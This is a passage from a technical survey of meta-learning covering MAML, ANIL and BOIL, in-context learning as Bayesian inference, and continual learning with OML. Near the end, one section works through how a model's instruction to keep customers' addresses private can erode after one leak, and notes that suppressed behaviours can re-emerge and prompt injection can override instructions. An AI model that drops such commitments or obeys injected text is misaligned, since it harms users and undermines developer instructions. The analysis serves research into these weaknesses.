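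In the two-task example, both batches of a task are identical, so the inner product is $a^2(\theta - c)^2$. It grows with distance from the task's solution, fastest for the steep task, so the term pushes the initialisation away from $c = 1$, as in the exact calculation. The expansion only holds for small steps. With a step of 0.1, it gives an initialisation of 0.590, close to the exact 0.599. With a step of 0.5, the expansion is useless because it gives the first task zero weight and the second a negative weight.

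Nichol and colleagues tested the analysis on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, by building the outer gradient from different combinations of four inner gradients. The first gradient alone did badly, as expected, since using it amounts to joint training. Two-step Reptile was noticeably worse than two-step first-order MAML, and every method improved with more batches. First-order MAML's accuracy fell when the batch for its last gradient overlapped with earlier ones. On MiniImagenet with one example per class, Reptile reached 49.97% under the same test conditions as MAML. Their reinforcement learning results were negative because joint training was already a strong baseline.

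### What the objective leaves out

Each term in $F$ evaluates a task's adapted weights on query examples from the same task, so $F$ does not measure the loss of $\theta_i'$ on another task $j$. In the two-task example, a step on the second task takes $\theta$ from 0.067 to 0.907 and raises the first task's loss from 0.002 to 0.41, but this increase does not affect the objective. The expansion also showed agreement only between batches of the same task. Whether a step on one task helps or harms another depends on the inner product between the gradients of *different* tasks, and the analysis contains no term that would raise it.

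The objective also leaves out later updates on other tasks. In the notation for carried-over updates, it contains $U(\theta, D_1)$ and $U(\theta, D_2)$, but never $U(U(\theta, D_1), D_2)$. It doesn't cover behaviour outside the task either. If a network adapts to tell five kinds of animal apart, the query examples show only those five kinds, so the objective doesn't constrain how the adapted network responds to anything else.

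MAML could still do well on any of the three despite these omissions. For example, a shared set of features might protect old tasks even though no term in the objective rewards it. This would be a side effect, and only a separate test could establish it.

### The original results

The results that made MAML popular all measure performance on a single task after a few steps. Besides the sine waves, Finn and colleagues tested it on image classification and simulated robots. The image tests included Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn 20 times. Given one example of each of five new characters, MAML classified further drawings with 98.7% accuracy. With 20 new characters, its accuracy was 95.8%.

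On MiniImagenet, which was harder, MAML classified images from five new classes with 48.7% accuracy after seeing one image of each. Ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning reached 28.9%, and guessing gives 20%. With five images of each class, MAML reached 63.1% and fine-tuning 49.8%, while the best earlier method in the comparison, which used a recurrent network to learn the update rule, reached 60.6%.

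In reinforcement learning, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" had to run in a given direction or at a given speed. MAML agents performed well after two or three gradient steps, each based on 20 or 40 attempts. Starting from ordinary pre-trained weights was sometimes worse than starting from random ones.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse?

Sensitivity to the task suggests that the network's weights are ready to change. But the same paper also describes MAML as building features that suit many tasks, so that fine-tuning mostly has to adjust the top layer. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested which description fits. They separated the network's head, its final layer, from the body, which turns an image into features. The head has to change for every task, because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next,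 so they tested whether the body changes too.

"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" reports experiments on networks trained with MAML on MiniImagenet, with layers frozen during adaptation. With nothing frozen, accuracy was 46.9% with one image per class and 63.1% with five. Freezing the whole body, which is every layer except the final one (the head), lowered accuracy to 46.3% and 61.0%. The paper also compares each layer's activity before and after adaptation, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The body layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5, a pattern already present a third of the way through training.

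This led Raghu and colleagues to a simpler algorithm, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the head, in both training and testing. Its accuracy was 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImagenet, and it was slightly ahead of MAML on Omniglot. They say it also matches MAML in reinforcement learning, but on one of three tasks, making the cheetah run in a given direction, ANIL's return was more than twice MAML's (363 against 170). When they removed the head after training and classified each new image by its similarity to the support images, with no adaptation, accuracy on MiniImagenet was 48.0% and 62.2%.

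The inner loop still mattered during training. Raghu and colleagues trained several bodies in different ways and tested them all without a head, on one image per class:

| How the body trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% |
| ANIL | 48.0% |
| Ordinary classification of all the training classes | 39.7% |
| No inner loop or head, comparison of features only | 38.3% |
| No training, random features | 32.9% |
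| All tasks together, with one shared head | 26.5% |

The result in the last row is probably another case of the sine-wave problem, because the same output has to stand for different classes in different tasks. But other researchers have obtained much better features from ordinary classification. Raghu and colleagues cite a comparison in which a simple baseline scored 48.24% and MAML scored 46.47%, so the advantage of MAML features in this table may depend on how well each method was tuned.

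*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reversed the design. The method, short for "body only update in inner loop", freezes the head and adapts only the body, so the features have to change to fit fixed decision boundaries. With five images per class, BOIL scored 66.5% on MiniImagenet, against 63.0% for ANIL and 61.8% for MAML. On a dataset of car models, BOIL scored 75.2%, ANIL 62.0% and MAML 53.2%. BOIL also did better when the test images came from a different domain. After training on cars and testing on MiniImagenet with one image per class, it scored 33.7%, against 28.7% for ANIL and 27.0% for MAML. All three scores are low, since guessing gives 20%.

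Oh and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the features is critical for meta-learning. Their results do not contradict the layer-freezing tests, because those tests examined networks trained with MAML, and BOIL is a different training procedure. BOIL's success does show that reusing features is not the only way to adapt quickly, and probably not the best way on unfamiliar material. The comparison somewhat favours BOIL, however. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit it better than the other two methods, although they say it still wins when each method has its best settings. They used a single inner step of size 0.5, whereas Raghu and colleagues trained with five steps of size 0.01.

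*Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough argument for why MAML would end up with a body that barely moves in the inner loop. When training has converged, the outer gradient is close to zero. If the inner step is small, the outer gradient is nearly the same as the ordinary gradient at the initialisation, so the inner loop has little gradient to follow. The paper also reports measurements of gradients in the body shrinking almost to zero during MAML training. But the argument assumes that the gradient vanishes for each task separately, and convergence only makes it vanish on average. In the two-task example, training has converged at 0.067, yet the second task's gradient there is −1.68. The argument works best for layers on which the tasks already agree.

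Feature reuse may help stability, since a body that hardly changes should not lose much of what it has learned. But Raghu and colleagues measured the change only over ten small steps from a fresh initialisation, and small changes could still add up if every task began where the last one ended.

### When the inner loop helps

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a common view that MAML works only if the best weights for different tasks are close enough together to be reached in a few steps from one starting point. In *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning*, Baik, Hong and Lee (2019) measured conflict between tasks by comparing the direction in which each task would move the initialisation with the direction of the combined update. The angles between them were larger in deeper layers. When tasks conflict, the initialisation is a compromise that may suit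 none of them well. Their remedy shrinks parts of the initialisation before adaptation, by an amount that depends on the layer and the task. They call this forgetting, but they don't mean the loss of earlier tasks.

Collins and colleagues call a task hard if gradient descent converges on it slowly, so in the two-task example the flat task is hard and the steep task is easy. In their analysis, MAML does well when the hard tasks have similar solutions, because the initialisation can then be close to all of them. The solutions to easy tasks can be farther away, because one gradient step covers most of the distance. If all the solutions are close together, joint training also does well, and the inner loop adds little.

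They make this precise for linear regression with a mixture of hard and easy tasks. Let $R$ measure the distance between the centre of the hard solutions and the centre of the easy ones, and let $r_H$ be the variance of the hard solutions. The remaining error after one step, compared with the best possible model for each task, is larger for joint training by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}.$$

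The formula requires the tasks to differ clearly in hardness, but not extremely, because a task with an almost flat loss contributes almost nothing to the total. It also requires many more adaptation samples than the problem has dimensions. Few-shot learning usually seems to violate that condition, although Collins and colleagues note that realistic data may have far fewer effective dimensions. With few samples, the inner step is noisy, so one step no longer solves the steep task and there is less reason to start so far from its solution.

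Their image experiments support part of this. In the hard Omniglot tasks, the network had to tell apart five characters from one alphabet. In the easy tasks, the characters came from five alphabets. With five hard alphabets in training and five in testing, accuracy on new hard tasks was 81.2% for MAML and 45.2% for joint training. With a single hard alphabet in each, which should make the hard tasks more alike, MAML rose to 95.4% while joint training barely changed, at 45.8%.

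Collins and colleagues conclude that MAML's advantage comes mainly from the hard tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first Omniglot experiment, the gap between MAML and joint training was even larger on new easy tasks (98.0% against 57.8%) than on hard ones. Joint training may be a weak baseline on such problems, since it must also handle outputs whose meaning changes from task to task.

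### Why gradient steps are said to be consistent

So far the test tasks have mostly resembled the training tasks. When they don't, MAML may have an advantage over learners that adapt through a learned update rule, such as a recurrent network that reads the support examples and outputs predictions or new weights. Nichol and colleagues say that MAML, unlike these learners, falls back on a sensible gradient-based algorithm when the data come from outside the training distribution.

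The quadratic tasks show why this could matter. Consider a learned rule that returns 0 or 1, whichever fits the data better. It solves both training tasks perfectly, which MAML does not. But on a task with $a = 1$ and $c = 10$, the rule returns 1 no matter how much data it gets. Gradient descent from 0.067 halves the distance to the solution with every step and is within 0.01 of it after ten steps. It would also converge from any other starting point. The gradient procedure is therefore statistically consistent on this task, while the learned rule is not. Some learned rules are consistent, but training on a fixed range of tasks does not guarantee it.

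Finn and Levine (2017) prove in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that gradient descent is, in principle, no less expressive than other ways of learning. For a deep enough ReLU network and a common loss such as squared error, there are initial weights from which one gradient step can approximate any function of the support examples and the test input that does not depend on the order of the examples. The proof requires depth because the gradient from one example can change a single weight matrix only by a matrix of rank one, while a chain of $N$ such layers allows a change of rank $N$ in their product. In their experiments, MAML initialisations also coped better with tasks outside the training distribution than learners that read in the whole support set, and resisted overfitting over many more steps than they had been trained for.

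However, the proof also weakens the argument for consistency. If one step from a suitable initialisation can imitate any learning procedure, it can imitate the rule that only returns 0 or 1. The first few steps of MAML may therefore depend on the training tasks as much as a recurrent network's output does. Any guarantee of consistency comes from taking further steps on more data, which few-shot learning by definition does not do.

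Even then, the guarantee holds only if the step size suits the new task. With a step size of 0.5, each update on a task with $a = 5$ multiplies the distance to the solution by −1.5, so the weights diverge. The network must also be able to represent the solution, and gradient descent must not get stuck in a poor minimum, which can't be ruled out for deep networks in general. ANIL gives up much of the guarantee by design, since its head can only combine the features that the frozen body provides. Xiong and colleagues found that poor exploration can also break the guarantee in reinforcement learning.

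Finally, the guarantee covers one task at a time. On the task with $c = 10$, gradient descent ends at 10 wherever it starts, so the final weight does not depend on the solutions at 0 and 1. A large network usually has many solutions to the same task, and the starting point affects which one it reaches. Earlier skills may therefore survive, but consistency on the new task does not require them to.

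## What does in-context adaptation optimise?

A system learns to adapt in context by training on sequence prediction, which minimises the total loss over all its predictions in each sequence. If the sequences come from many tasks and the training uses log loss, the best possible predictor is Bayesian, with the mix of tasks in the training data as its prior. Unlike MAML's objective, this loss includes the system's first prediction, made before it has seen any evidence.

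### How a network learns an update rule

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal memory. At each step it takes the latest item $x_{t-1}$ and the old memory $m_{t-1}$, and produces a prediction $\pi_t$ and a new memory:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f_w(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1}).$$

In the training procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe, the outer loop picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and sets the memory to a fixed starting state. The network predicts each item before seeing it, and a gradient step on the weights $w$ then reduces the total loss. The network never receives the task's identity, so it can only improve on a prediction averaged over tasks by storing information about the task in its memory. After training, changes in the memory serve as the inner loop.

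Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten-flip sequences from coins with unknown biases. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, so its possible states form a grid in which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. The network's memory states formed almost the same grid, although nobody had programmed it to count.

A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, has no separate memory of this kind. Its attention layers combine information from all the earlier positions in the sequence, so the context serves as its memory. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a model without memory cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor, however large the model is.

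### Why log loss leads to Bayes

The usual loss for probabilities is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of drawing task $\tau$ in training, and $p(x \mid \tau)$ the probability that this task generates the sequence $x$. A predictor $\pi$ gives the whole sequence a probability $\pi(x)$, the product of its predictions for the individual items. Its average loss is

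$$L(\pi) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau) \sum_x p(x \mid \tau) \log \pi(x) = -\sum_x \xi(x) \log \pi(x),$$

where

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, p(x \mid \tau)$$

is the mixture of all the tasks. We can swap the sums because $\pi(x)$ doesn't depend on $\tau$. Now compare $\pi$ with a predictor that uses $\xi$ itself:

$$L(\pi) - L(\xi) = \sum_x \xi(x) \log \frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)} = D_{\text{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi) \geq 0.$$

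The excess loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The mixture $\xi$ is therefore the unique best predictor.

A mixture may sound like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt. By the rules of conditional probability, its forecast of the next item is

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t}),$$

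where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before item $t$. Each task's forecast gets a weight $p(\tau \mid x_{<t})$, which is the task's probability after Bayes' rule has taken account of the data so far. A network that reaches the minimum must give the same predictions, whether or not it represents the tasks or their weights explicitly.

Genewein and colleagues say that for a trained network to be Bayes-optimal, some setting of its weights must produce the Bayesian predictions, and training must find that setting. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the minimum "very strong". They add that the network's behaviour in situations it never met in training, such as longer sequences, depends on how well it generalises.

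### Two coins and a swap

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After one head, the probability that the coin is the 80% one is 0.8, so the best prediction of another head is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Now suppose that before each later flip there is a 0.3 chance that someone swaps the coin for the other one. The probability that the second flip uses the 80% coin is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$, and the best prediction becomes

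$$0.62 \times 0.8 + 0.38 \times 0.2 = 0.572.$$

The table gives the best prediction of heads after several histories.

| Flips so far | Same coin throughout | Coin may change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.68 | 0.572 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.5 | 0.450 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.5 | 0.550 |
| Ten heads | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Ten heads, then tails | 0.800 | 0.457 |

After ten heads, a single tail makes almost no difference to the best prediction if the coin never changes, but it outweighs all ten heads if the coin may be swapped. Each possible swap multiplies the influence of an old flip by 0.4, so the best predictor soon loses nearly all the information in that flip. The optimal solution therefore includes forgetting, in the sense of discounting old evidence.

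A predictor that fails to forget can do worse than one that learns nothing. Suppose the coin may change between flips, but the predictor still gives heads a probability of 0.68 after seeing one head. Its average excess loss on the second flip is about 0.026 nats, compared with 0.010 nats for a predictor that ignores the first flip and predicts 0.5.

The training distribution therefore determines both how much a network should discount old evidence and which tests of coherence are fair. After one head, the optimal predictor for changing coins assigns heads a probability of 0.572 on the second flip but 0.529 on the third, which violates the martingale property. This violation is consistent with exact Bayesian inference because the flips are not exchangeable.

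### Do trained networks match the Bayesian predictor?

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, a recurrent network had to predict the next observation from a distribution with unknown parameters, such as a biased coin or a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average rewards and must balance trying both against using the better one. Each episode had 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each task.

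They gave a trained network and the Bayes-optimal solution the same observations and added up the KL divergences between their predictions. For the bandits they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. On both measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal solutions. Networks with different random starting weights differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

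Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the trained networks computed their answers in the same way as the Bayesian solutions. They treated each system as a machine that moves between internal states, and trained a small extra network to translate the states of one machine into states of the other. If the translated states give the same outputs, the second machine can simulate the first. The Bayesian solutions simulated the trained networks very well, but simulation in the other direction wasn't always accurate.

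The likely reason is that a trained network's state may depend on the order of the flips, while the Bayesian state depends only on the counts. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same Bayesian state, but may lead to two network states that give nearly the same prediction. Network states can then be translated into Bayesian states, but not the reverse, because a single Bayesian state can't be mapped to two network states. Log loss does not penalise a network for keeping such redundant distinctions, as long as its predictions within the training length are right. The networks still did well in episodes of 30 steps, but this is only a short extension beyond the training length.

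The simulation test also has a weakness. Even untrained networks often had states that translated well, probably because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state. Comparing outputs therefore gives better evidence than comparing states.

Bayesian beliefs also don't guarantee steady behaviour. Ortega and colleagues describe agents that learn to imitate an expert for each task and act by Thompson sampling, drawing each action at random according to their current beliefs about the task. Such an agent may follow a different expert's policy at each step if it updates its beliefs after every step. Their remedy is to update only after longer stretches, such as a whole episode.

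### Sequences that change partway through

Mikulik and colleagues reset their networks' memory before every episode, so the networks never had to detect a change of task. Genewein and colleagues instead trained networks on sequences of 256 zeros and ones, in which the probability of a one changed abruptly at unmarked points. The networks included simple recurrent ones, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more stable memory) and transformers. For two of the rules that determined when the probability changed, the researchers could compute the exact Bayesian predictions.

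The best networks of nearly every type came close to the optimum, and only the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error under one of the rules. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned when to expect them and did as well as a predictor that was told of every change and reset its counts each time.

This setting is closer to carried-over updates than MAML's is, because the training loss includes the effect of one segment on the next. But Genewein and colleagues drew each segment's probability independently. Once a change is certain, the old segment doesn't help predict what follows, and retaining what the network learned there would reduce the loss only if old segments came back.

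The learned updating also reflects the assumptions of its training. Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on sequences whose segments had random lengths. Networks trained on one of the Bayesian rules were slightly more robust than that rule's exact algorithm, and those that had matched the algorithm more closely seemed less robust. On sequences of up to 4,096 items, 16 times the training length, performance got worse for every architecture but did not collapse.

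### Language models as implicit Bayesians

Ortega and colleagues show that this kind of learning can arise without anyone designing the tasks, when a learner with finitely many memory states trains on one endless stream of data. At least one memory state must keep recurring, and the stretches of data between its recurrences work like separate training sequences with different hidden tasks. They warn that the designer can't easily control what such a system learns.

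Text has plenty of hidden structure for a predictor to infer. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every training document has a latent concept, an unstated theme that shapes the whole text. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept. Given a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, it can infer that the next word should be a nationality. Its prediction averages over concepts:

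$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the concept.

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can succeed anyway if, for every wrong concept $\theta$, the examples contain enough evidence against it:

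$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true concept and $k$ is the number of tokens in each example. The left side measures how well an example separates the two concepts, and the right side bounds the error from the unnatural start of each example and the marker between examples. When the condition holds, the wrong concepts lose their weight as examples accumulate, and the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one.

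The proof assumes that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. It also assumes that the language model fits the training distribution exactly and that training covered the prompt's concept. The theory therefore explains how a model could recognise a kind of task it saw in training, but doesn't address whether it can learn a new one.

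On synthetic data of this kind, Xie and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs adapted in context, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. But larger models adapted better than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, which the theory doesn't explain. Performance also depended on the order of the examples, and in some settings a model did better with no examples. Few-shot prompts are unlikely to occur in training text, so two models can have the same average loss and still respond to them differently.

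More recent work supports the Bayesian account in controlled settings and is more cautious about natural language. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts. It cites experiments from the same year by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who compared small transformers with exact Bayesian answers, as evidence that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large language models and to steering, in which engineers directly alter a model's internal activity. A Bayesian description of behaviour can be useful even if the network doesn't carry out Bayesian calculations. Separate tests, such as those by Falck and colleagues, are needed to establish whether deployed models update coherently.

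Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a more exact statement for regression problems. Under squared loss, the average error of any in-context predictor splits into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian prediction, and better pre-training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the Bayesian predictor, and only more examples in the context can reduce it. The identity holds for every predictor, even a bad one, so it doesn't by itself show that transformers are Bayesian. The evidence for that is a bound on the Bayes gap. The bound is proved for a simplified transformer that averages all the examples with equal weight, so their order cannot affect its prediction.

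In their experiments with a more standard transformer, the gap shrank with more training prompts and with longer ones, as the bound suggests. They also show that, under certain assumptions, uncertainty about the task type vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate. They conclude that few-shot benchmarks mainly measure how well a model identifies the task type, and that longer contexts are needed to test learning within it.

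### Gradient descent inside the context

Another account describes the procedure a transformer carries out. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which summarises this work, Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers trained on linear regression can imitate gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard method that favours small weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained on such tasks approximate gradient descent and can learn refinements of it.

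The idea is easiest to see with a single step. Let a linear model predict $w \cdot x$, start with $w = 0$, and take one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on half the squared error over the examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The new weights are $\alpha \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

$$\alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

An attention layer can compute this sum by comparing the new input with each earlier one, using the result as a weight, and adding up the weighted outputs. The gradient step acts on a small linear model that exists only in the network's activity. Ahn and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, the transformer they studied performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before applying it. Each additional layer can perform another step.

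One objection is that these results concern simplified networks and regression problems. Standard attention converts the products $x_i \cdot x_q$ into positive weights that add up to one, instead of using them directly. Showing that a transformer can carry out gradient descent also doesn't establish that a language model trained on text does so.

Another problem is that language models can change their answers when the examples are reordered, whereas the sum above stays the same. This is equally a problem for a Bayesian account that treats the examples as exchangeable.

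One account describes which predictions are best and the other describes a way of computing them, so they are less opposed than they may seem. For linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayesian prediction matches that of ridge regression. Suppose there is one weight, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and the only example has $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The Bayesian estimate of the weight is $xy/(x^2 + 1) = 1$, and one gradient step of size 0.5 also gives 1. With $x = 2$ and $y = 2$, the Bayesian estimate is 0.8, but the same step gives 2. Where the two disagree, training favours the Bayesian answer, so a network that can only take a fixed gradient step will have a higher loss. Wakayama and Suzuki similarly regard gradient descent as a special procedure for linear settings and the Bayesian predictor as the general target.

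### The effect of task diversity

The Bayesian account does not specify which prior a network learns. If training uses a limited number of tasks, the network could treat these as the only possibilities or infer the broader range they came from. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the corresponding Bayesian solutions the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. The two-coin predictor above is a memorising predictor. After ten heads, it gives another head a probability of 0.80, whereas the Bayesian predictor with the uniform prior gives 0.92.

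In one study, transformers were trained on three problems: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. With few training tasks the networks behaved like a memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like a generalising one. With intermediate numbers, they generalised at first but memorised later in training, and so got worse at new tasks although the training distribution had not changed. This is forgetting in the outer loop, where the network loses a way of adapting to new tasks.

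Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift to memorising as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but a solution that stores many separate tasks is more complex, and networks tend to find simple solutions first. A formula with three fitted parameters predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights. It also predicted that the shift takes disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows, which the experiments confirmed.

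Both predictors are Bayesian, so a network could stay close to coherent throughout this change and still respond quite differently to the same context. The finding also suggests that no single algorithm describes all in-context adaptation. But the experiments used small transformers and artificial tasks, and it is unclear where a large language model, trained on very varied text, would fall on this scale.

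### Where the guarantee ends

The derivation from log loss guarantees coherence only at the exact optimum, and only for histories that can occur in training. We can see how the guarantee weakens by splitting the excess loss into steps:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_t \sum_{x_{<t}} \xi(x_{<t})\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The training loss weights each history by its probability in training. Suppose a network gives an event a probability of 1% where the Bayesian predictor gives it 99%, but only after a history that occurs once in a million sequences. The error adds less than 0.000005 to the average loss. A long record of one user's requests or a hostile prompt may be that rare in training, so a low training loss is weak evidence of how the network will update on it.

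Wakayama and Suzuki show that if the inputs in a prompt come from a different distribution than those in training, the Bayes gap can grow at most in proportion to the distance between the distributions. This bound requires the tasks and the noise to stay the same, and both the Bayesian predictor and the network to meet smoothness conditions. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that meets a new kind of task.

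Commitments have a different problem, which would remain even if the network were exactly optimal. Next-token loss rewards accurate prediction of text and has no separate term for keeping an instruction. Suppose every training transcript opens with an instruction to keep customers' addresses private. In 95% of transcripts the assistant is careful and reveals an address in 1% of its replies to requests for one. In the other 5% it is careless and reveals one in half of those replies. At the first request, the optimal predicted probability of a leak is 3.45%. After one leak, Bayes' rule raises it to 36.5%, because the leak is strong evidence that the transcript is a careless one. If the model's predictions serve as the assistant's replies, one leak therefore makes a leak at the next request about ten times as likely.

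In later training, developers can add a separate term that penalises each leak, whatever the transcripts contain. Without it, the instruction is only one more piece of evidence about how the text will continue. Wakayama and Suzuki cite 2025 work by Arora and colleagues, whose Bayesian scaling laws predict that suppressed behaviours can re-emerge when the context contains many examples. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the mechanisms behind few-shot adaptation also make language models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text from an outside source overrides the user's or developer's instructions.

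## Does training for fast adaptation prevent forgetting?

Training for fast adaptation does not by itself prevent forgetting. MAML's objective does not measure how well a network performs one task after adapting to another. A single network that keeps its updates tends to forget earlier tasks unless they have a lot in common with later ones. Researchers have achieved much better retention by including performance on earlier tasks in the outer loop's objective, although the best results also depend on freezing most of the network.

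The two quadratic tasks illustrate the problem. Task 1 has its solution at 0, task 2 has the steeper loss and its solution at 1, and the step size is 0.5. Suppose a learner starts at MAML's initialisation, adapts to task 2 and then returns to task 1, keeping both updates.

| | $\theta$ | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML's initialisation | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.783 |
| After a step on task 2 | 0.907 | 0.411 | 0.008 |
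| After a further step on task 1 | 0.453 | 0.103 | 0.269 |
| For comparison: reset, then a step on task 1 | 0.034 | 0.0006 | 0.841 |

After adapting to task 2, the learner learns task 1 more slowly than it did from the initialisation. One step on task 1 now leaves a loss about 180 times as high as the same step from the initialisation. The learner would need five steps to get the loss below 0.0006, compared with one from the initialisation.

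MAML's advantage over joint training disappears too. Starting from the joint solution of 0.643, the same two updates give a total loss on both tasks of 0.358, slightly lower than the 0.372 from MAML's initialisation. If the updates keep alternating, each round multiplies the influence of the starting point by 0.05, so every starting point soon leads to the same cycle between 0.947 and 0.474.

This example is more extreme than most real cases because no single weight can fit both tasks. A larger network that receives a label identifying the task could fit both, but updates for the second task may still worsen its performance on the first.

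### When an update harms another task

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses at the current weights. After a small step on task 2, the loss on task 1 is approximately

$$L_1(\theta - \alpha g_2) \approx L_1(\theta) - \alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

The step on task 2 also lowers the loss on task 1 if the inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use this sign to define transfer and interference between any two examples. The definition is symmetric, so if learning one example interferes with another, learning the second also interferes with the first.

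The approximation can greatly underestimate how much the loss on task 1 rises. At MAML's initialisation, $g_1$ is 0.067 and $g_2$ is −1.68, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.056, but the actual rise is 0.409. The remaining 0.352 comes from the next term of the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 g_2^\top H_1 g_2$, where $H_1$ is the Hessian of task 1's loss. When a network has learned a task well, that task's gradient is close to zero, and so is the inner product, but a large step for another task can still move the weights far from the solution.

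Interference can also occur when the tasks are compatible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach the bottom-right corner of one room, then trained it to reach the top-left corner of a second. The agent always received the room's number, so one network could have represented both policies, but its performance in the first room still collapsed as it trained in the second. An agent whose features were completely separate for the two rooms kept its performance in the first. How a network represents its inputs can therefore determine whether it forgets, which suggests training the representation to reduce forgetting.

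### Putting earlier tasks into the objective

Javed and White (2019) do this with online-aware meta-learning (OML) in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*. They split the network in two. A representation network with weights $\theta$ turns each input into a list of features, and a prediction network with weights $W$ turns the features into an answer. Only $W$ changes in the inner loop.

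Each round of training simulates a short life of continual learning:

1. The experimenter draws a stream of data in which all the examples of one task come before those of the next.
2. The prediction network takes one gradient step per example (or small batch), in order, and keeps every update.
3. The outer loop measures the loss of the resulting network on data from the whole stream, both early and late.
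4. It traces this loss back through all the simulated steps and changes $\theta$, along with the starting value of $W$, to reduce it.

In symbols, the inner loop computes

$$W_j = W_{j-1} - \alpha \nabla_W\, \ell(\theta, W_{j-1}; x_j, y_j), \qquad j = 1, \ldots, k,$$

and the outer loop solves

$$\min_{\theta, W_0} \sum_i L_i(\theta, W_k),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $L_i$ is the loss over all the tasks in stream $i$. For a stream of two tasks, this objective scores the result of adapting to task 1 and then to task 2 on both of them. After training, the engineer freezes $\theta$ and lets only $W$ learn from new streams.

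Tracing a loss back through 1,000 steps takes a lot of computation, so Javed and White work through image streams five steps at a time and measure the loss on everything up to that point after each group of five. The outer loop accounts for the damage that the latest five updates do to earlier classes, but not for effects that take longer to build up.

### A direct comparison with MAML

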